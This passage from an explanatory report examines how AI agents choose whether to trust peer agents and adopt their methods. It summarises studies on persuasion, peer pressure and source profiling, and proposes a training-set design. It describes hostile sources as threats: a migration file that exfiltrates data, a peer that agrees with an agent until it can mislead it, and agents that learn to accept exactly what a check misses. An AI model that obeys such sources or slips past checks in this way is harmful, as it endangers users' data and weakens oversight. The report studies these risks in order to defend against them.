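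The histories were also short. The listener in the scout test made at most 15 decisions, agents in the message-board study carried nothing from one run to the next, and Jha and colleagues' agents kept only the latest skill they had seen in full. These results may therefore understate what agents could do with a longer record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that most models given a history of past interactions picked out the most reliable of four peers over 90% of the time on a broad academic benchmark, although two small models managed only 40% to 53% on harder science questions. Picking out a good peer from a record someone else has assembled is easier than deciding whom to test to build one, and the agents that settled on a peer too early went wrong in deciding whom to test.

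Most of the groups also consisted of copies of a single model. Copies share blind spots, but they may also find it easier to agree on a format and understand one another's notes, so mixed groups could do better or worse. Eichhorn and colleagues say they do not know whether a model that stays silent among its own copies would answer a post from a different model. The database agent found its migration file on the open web, so a different model may well have written it.

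The sources that misled agents in these tests followed a script. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives a good reason for this. Live peers would vary in accuracy and influence one another, so each model would face different pressure. It also notes that a model that receives only text cannot tell a scripted answer from a live one. But a real attacker, unlike a script, can see which files agents accept and publish more like them.

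A score of 2.56 therefore depends on both the agent and the particular unsound methods in the test. Suppose the discerning agent accepts 10 of 100 unsound files, and the attacker keeps only those 10. The agent might then accept nearly all the unsound files it meets while still accepting 90% of sound ones, and its d′ would fall to zero or below. A tester can anticipate this by writing new unsound files modeled on the ones the agent accepted and running the test again.

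## Can agents be trained to choose better?

Developers can train an agent to choose sources and methods well, instead of relying on the judgment it picked up while learning other tasks. The first experiments of this kind used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its settings to make rewarded actions more likely. The agents moved around simulated worlds and used no language, but the experiments showed that having an expert nearby is not enough for an agent to learn from it.

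### Learning to follow an expert

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, put novices and experts in a grid world with three identical-looking goal tiles. An agent earned 1 point for its first tile and 1 for each later tile it reached in the right order, and lost 1.5 for each wrong one. It could find the order by trial and error or by watching an expert.

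Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, even when the novices could see experts. In every run, the novices learned to stop after the first tile. The learning rule multiplies each adjustment by the novice's own reward, so a novice that watches an expert open a locked door but earns nothing itself learns nothing from what it saw.

The researchers therefore gave novices a second objective: predicting what they would see next. To predict a scene with an expert in it, a novice must learn how the expert behaves. Most runs with this objective produced novices that outscored the experts, although some failed completely. A simpler objective, reconstructing the current scene, helped less.

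The environment mattered too. Agents did not come to rely on experts when wrong tiles carried no penalty. Each agent also turned from red to blue as it earned rewards and back to red when it made a mistake, so novices could see who was doing well. Novices that always trained beside experts eventually stopped searching when alone. In one run, an agent switched to 75% solo practice could both follow experts and search alone. It did better alone than agents that had only trained alone.

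Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, moved the task to a three-dimensional world and asked whether an agent could also remember a route after the demonstrator had left. They measured this as

½ × (score with the demonstrator − score alone) / demonstrator's score + ½ × (score when it leaves halfway − score alone) / demonstrator's score

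An agent that ignores the demonstrator scores about 0, one that follows perfectly but forgets the route scores 0.75, and one that follows and remembers scores about 1.

The agent learned to imitate only when it had a memory, had a demonstrator to watch and was also trained to predict the demonstrator's position. If any of these was missing, it scored nothing. To remember the route, it also had to train with a demonstrator that disappeared at random. In complex worlds, it needed tasks that became harder as it improved.

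In 1,000 trials with two equally good routes, the finished agent always took the one it had seen demonstrated. But it also followed a demonstrator that took a wrong route, and then repeated the mistake when alone. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reports that the agent also kept following a demonstrator that switched from a right route to a wrong one halfway through.

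Neither team tested hostile sources. Ndousse and colleagues' experts earned rewards under the same rules as the novices, so the same routes worked for both, and the experts could not fake their colors. The team tried less skilled experts, which helped novices less, but left experts with different goals to later work. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent met only near-perfect demonstrators in training, so it had no reason to learn to doubt them. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest adding noisy demonstrators and demonstrators with other goals, so that an agent learns whom to follow and when to explore alone.

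### Accepting and resisting persuasion

Training a language model only to resist bad advice can make it reject good advice as well. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers appeared in it and in the rest of the conversation. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples where the model should resist persuasion and where it should accept it.

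The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The last two columns give its accuracy before and after a user doubted its answer without giving a reason.

| Training | Misinformation adopted | Accuracy before the challenge | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Only to accept | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Only to resist | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

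Models trained only to resist persuasion were the best protected against misinformation, but they did badly on a test that mixed good and bad persuasion. Balanced training, which teaches models to accept good persuasion as well as resist bad persuasion, raised average accuracy on that test from 48.9% to 63.9% across three models.

The balanced models had learned to compare the answers rather than their sources, and they changed their own answer when they rated the alternative as more likely. This is of limited use to the database agent, which may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar way of copying records is plausible.

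### Gains and losses under peer pressure

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, added peers with track records. Their benchmark, KAIROS, first records a model's own answer to a question, then shows the model some past rounds and the answers of simulated peers, which may support or oppose its own.

Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that the model keeps, and utility is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects. If the model starts out right on a share p of questions, its accuracy after seeing its peers is

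p × resistance + (1 − p) × utility

Song and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable settings). Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct answers in its training examples, raised utility by 6.6 points on average but lowered resistance by 16.3. For a model that starts out right on 60% of questions, that is a gain of 2.6 points and a loss of 9.8.

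The fine-tuned models may have learned only to copy their peers. They improved most when peers gave the right answer, with Llama-3B's utility rising from 44.1% to 94.5%. When peers gave a plausible wrong answer, fine-tuned models could do worse than before training.

Reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning. It kept resistance within a point of its original level and still improved utility. The best version rewarded only a correct final answer and did not constrain the model's reasoning. It averaged 65.6% accuracy without peers and 60.7% with them, compared with 44.2% with peers after fine-tuning. Rewarding the model for debating with itself brought no benefit. Accuracy fell further when peers appeared if the training examples had no peers or included only questions the model had found difficult.

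Even the best training therefore left models less accurate with peers than without them. This is partly because the benchmark's peers are right only about a third of the time, so a model would do well to ignore most of them. The peers' track records didn't help models choose, because a peer's "trust level" measured how often it had agreed with the model, not how often it had been right. Song and colleagues also set this level independently of the peer's next answer. Past agreement still swayed the models. Before training, Qwen-14B kept 73.6% of its correct answers against one kind of opposing peer that had never agreed with it, but only 51.2% when that peer had always agreed. A hostile source could exploit this by agreeing with an agent until it is ready to mislead it.

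### Judging the source before reading its answer

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, a peer's record does predict whether its next answer will be right. The researchers first rewarded small models for correct answers while showing them five past rounds with one reliable and one unreliable peer. Accuracy rose, but the models mostly ignored the record. When the peers swapped roles at test time, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on math problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, because it was relying on the peers' current arguments.

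The remedy was to split the decision into two steps. The model first sees only the past rounds and writes a profile of each peer, so a persuasive new answer can't influence the profiles. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the past rounds.

The researchers also added a peer recognition reward, which gives the model 1 for naming the most reliable peer in its profile and 0 otherwise. On math problems where peers showed only their final answers, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 73.0% with a single stage, and 75.7% with two stages and a reward for the final answer alone. Adding the recognition reward raised the two-stage score to 81.1%. It lowered the single-stage score to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current answers.

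In a harder test, one peer was always right and three were always wrong. The table shows accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions. In the last column, the peer with the good record gives a wrong answer.

| Model | Without the record | With a profile | With a profile, after the reliable peer turns bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% |
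| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

Small models gained about 12 points. Most larger ones gained less because they already answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 3 Flash gained 13 and came close to a perfect score.

Much of this benefit came without training. The researchers trained only the two Qwen models and told the others to work in two stages. Qwen 3-4B scored 84.4% with a profile before training and 82.2% after, a drop of two questions. Training did help Qwen 3-8B, whose score rose from 70.0% to 83.3%.

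All five models did worse with a profile than without one once the trusted peer began to mislead them. For the three larger models, the profile is worth having only if the peer misleads them on fewer than about 40% of questions. That threshold treats every question as equally important, but a hostile source would save its bad advice for high-stakes tasks, such as changes to a live database.

A profile can also weaken a model's own judgment. On 40 science questions that all four peers got wrong, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.5% without the record and 35.0% with a profile. Its score rose to 55.0% when the researchers had it work out its own answer separately and then gave it that answer alongside the peers' answers.

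### A training set for adopting methods

These studies suggest how a developer could build a training set that teaches agents when to adopt another agent's method. The design below draws on them but has not been tested.

The developer needs tasks whose outcomes software can fully measure. For migrations, the agent could work on copies of databases filled with invented orders. The software would record speed, missing or orphaned records, and any data sent outside. If it measured only speed, the agent would learn to accept a fast migration method even if it stole the customer table.

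The next step is to create sources and vary their provenance, competence and intent independently. One file might be a genuine, signed script from an expert thief. Another might come from a helpful beginner, and a third from an honest expert whose file was altered in transit. If every hostile source in training also wrote badly, the agent could score well by rejecting bad writing and would then trust the first hostile source that wrote well. Training should also vary how well the method fits the user, for example by offering the same file to companies that close at night and companies that never close.

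If each of these four factors were favorable half the time, only one method in sixteen would be sound, and the agent would learn to refuse nearly everything. To make half the methods sound while keeping the factors independent, each factor must be favorable about 84% of the time.

Each source also needs a history of how its earlier methods turned out, not of whether it agreed with the agent. Some sources should turn hostile after a long good record. In some rounds every source should be bad, and in others there should be no source at all, so that the agent can still work alone. The developer should also include matched cases, where the same file comes from sources with different records. If the agent never changes its decision between them, it is ignoring the record.

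In each round, the agent would first outline its own method. It would then write a profile of the source from the history alone, and only after that read the file and choose to adopt, test or refuse it.

The reward for the final outcome could use the values from the earlier migration example, with 1 for adopting a sound method, −9 for an unsound one, 0 for refusing and −0.2 for each test. A separate reward, applied only to the profile, would cover the choice of source. *Epistemic Context Learning* always included one reliable peer, so its models never had to answer that nobody was good enough. Here, "none" must be a possible answer. The developer could also have the agent state a probability q that the source's next method is sound, and reward it with

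1 − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the method proves sound and 0 if not. This reward is highest on average when q is the true probability, which the agent needs in order to apply its adoption threshold.

Finally, the developer should reserve whole kinds of source and deception for testing, not just individual files. For example, an agent might train on cases involving thieves and careless authors, then be tested on a publisher that changes its file after approval. The test should measure how often the agent accepts sound methods as well as unsound ones, and compare the agent with an untrained model that follows the same two stages. Without that comparison, the developer could credit training with a gain that the procedure alone would have produced.

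### What the developers' rules ask

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rules on how their models should treat messages from other agents. OpenAI's Model Spec assigns authority based on where text comes from, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude assigns it based on each party's role. Neither gives a peer agent's message authority by default.

The constitution also states that Claude should treat the agents it works with much like colleagues, with reasonable good faith but some guardedness, and revise its view of them as it sees how they behave. If an agent passes on an approval it cannot grant itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself.

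Both sets of rules protect the database agent from a peer that orders it to change the backup schedule. But an agent could follow either set perfectly and still adopt an honest peer's migration that leaves orphaned records, because a rule about authority does not show whether a method works.

The rules would still be useful in training as a fixed constraint. Suppose a file contains an unauthorized command that happens to do no harm. A reward based only on outcomes would teach the agent that obeying unauthorized commands is fine. The developer should penalize obeying them even when no harm results.

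### Training or outside checks?

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should be demonstrably competent and make claims that others can test, and that technical systems around the agents should track provenance.

An operator can add outside checks to any model, as with the vigilance harness, and correct them without retraining. A block on network access still works when the model has been fooled. But it doesn't help an agent judge whether a twenty-minute lock suits a company that never closes. Training might improve that kind of judgment, though every copy of the trained model would make the same mistakes.

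A trained agent's judgment and a trial in an isolated environment work best together when they fail on different methods. Suppose the agent accepts 10 of 100 unsound methods, and the trial catches 90% of such methods. If their failures are independent, only one unsound method gets through on average. But if the developer used the same trial to calculate rewards during training, the agent may have learned to accept exactly the methods the trial misses, and all ten could get through. The operator should therefore keep some checks out of training.

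### Objections to training

Training could make agents so suspicious that they reject good help. A balanced mix of sound and unsound examples reduces this risk, but the right balance depends on where the agent will work. Suppose a warning sign is four times as common in unsound files as in sound ones. If half of all files are sound, a file with that sign has a 20% chance of being sound. If 95% are sound, the chance is about 83%. On a practice database, where the threshold for adopting a file is 50%, the agent should refuse the file in the first case and adopt it in the second. An agent trained on files that are half unsound may therefore refuse too many at a company where nearly all files are sound. Telling the agent how common unsound files are, and varying that share in training, might help.

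Adversaries can also learn to fake the cues that agents are trained to rely on. Agents in Ndousse and colleagues' world couldn't do this, because the software turned an agent blue only when it earned rewards, but publishers on a skill marketplace can inflate their own installation counts. An adversary can even use a genuine record of success to win misplaced trust, as when models trusted a formerly reliable peer. Adding known tricks to the training set protects against those tricks, but attackers can keep trying new ones on the finished model. Results that the agent measures itself are harder to fake than a source's description or popularity, although a source can still hide a fault that the agent's tests don't cover.

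The last objection is that if every agent learned to wait for an expert, there would be nobody to follow. Ndousse and colleagues' best novices benefited from letting an expert search for the right order and take the penalties, and followed only once the route was safe. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025) similarly reports that when every agent started from scratch, with no expert among them, adding a prediction objective like Ndousse and colleagues' did not help and nearly always made the agents worse.

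Solo practice preserves the ability to explore, but an agent with that ability may still prefer to wait for another agent to explore. A developer could change that preference by adding a training bonus for independent work. In the earlier example of Rogers's model, individual learners earned 0.6, and copying spread until copiers earned the same. With a bonus of 0.2 for learning alone, copying would stop spreading when five ninths of the population copied. The average payoff, not counting the bonus, would then be about 0.71, the highest that any mix of copying and learning alone can reach. A developer would not know the right bonus in advance, and too large a bonus would make agents repeat work that others had already done well.
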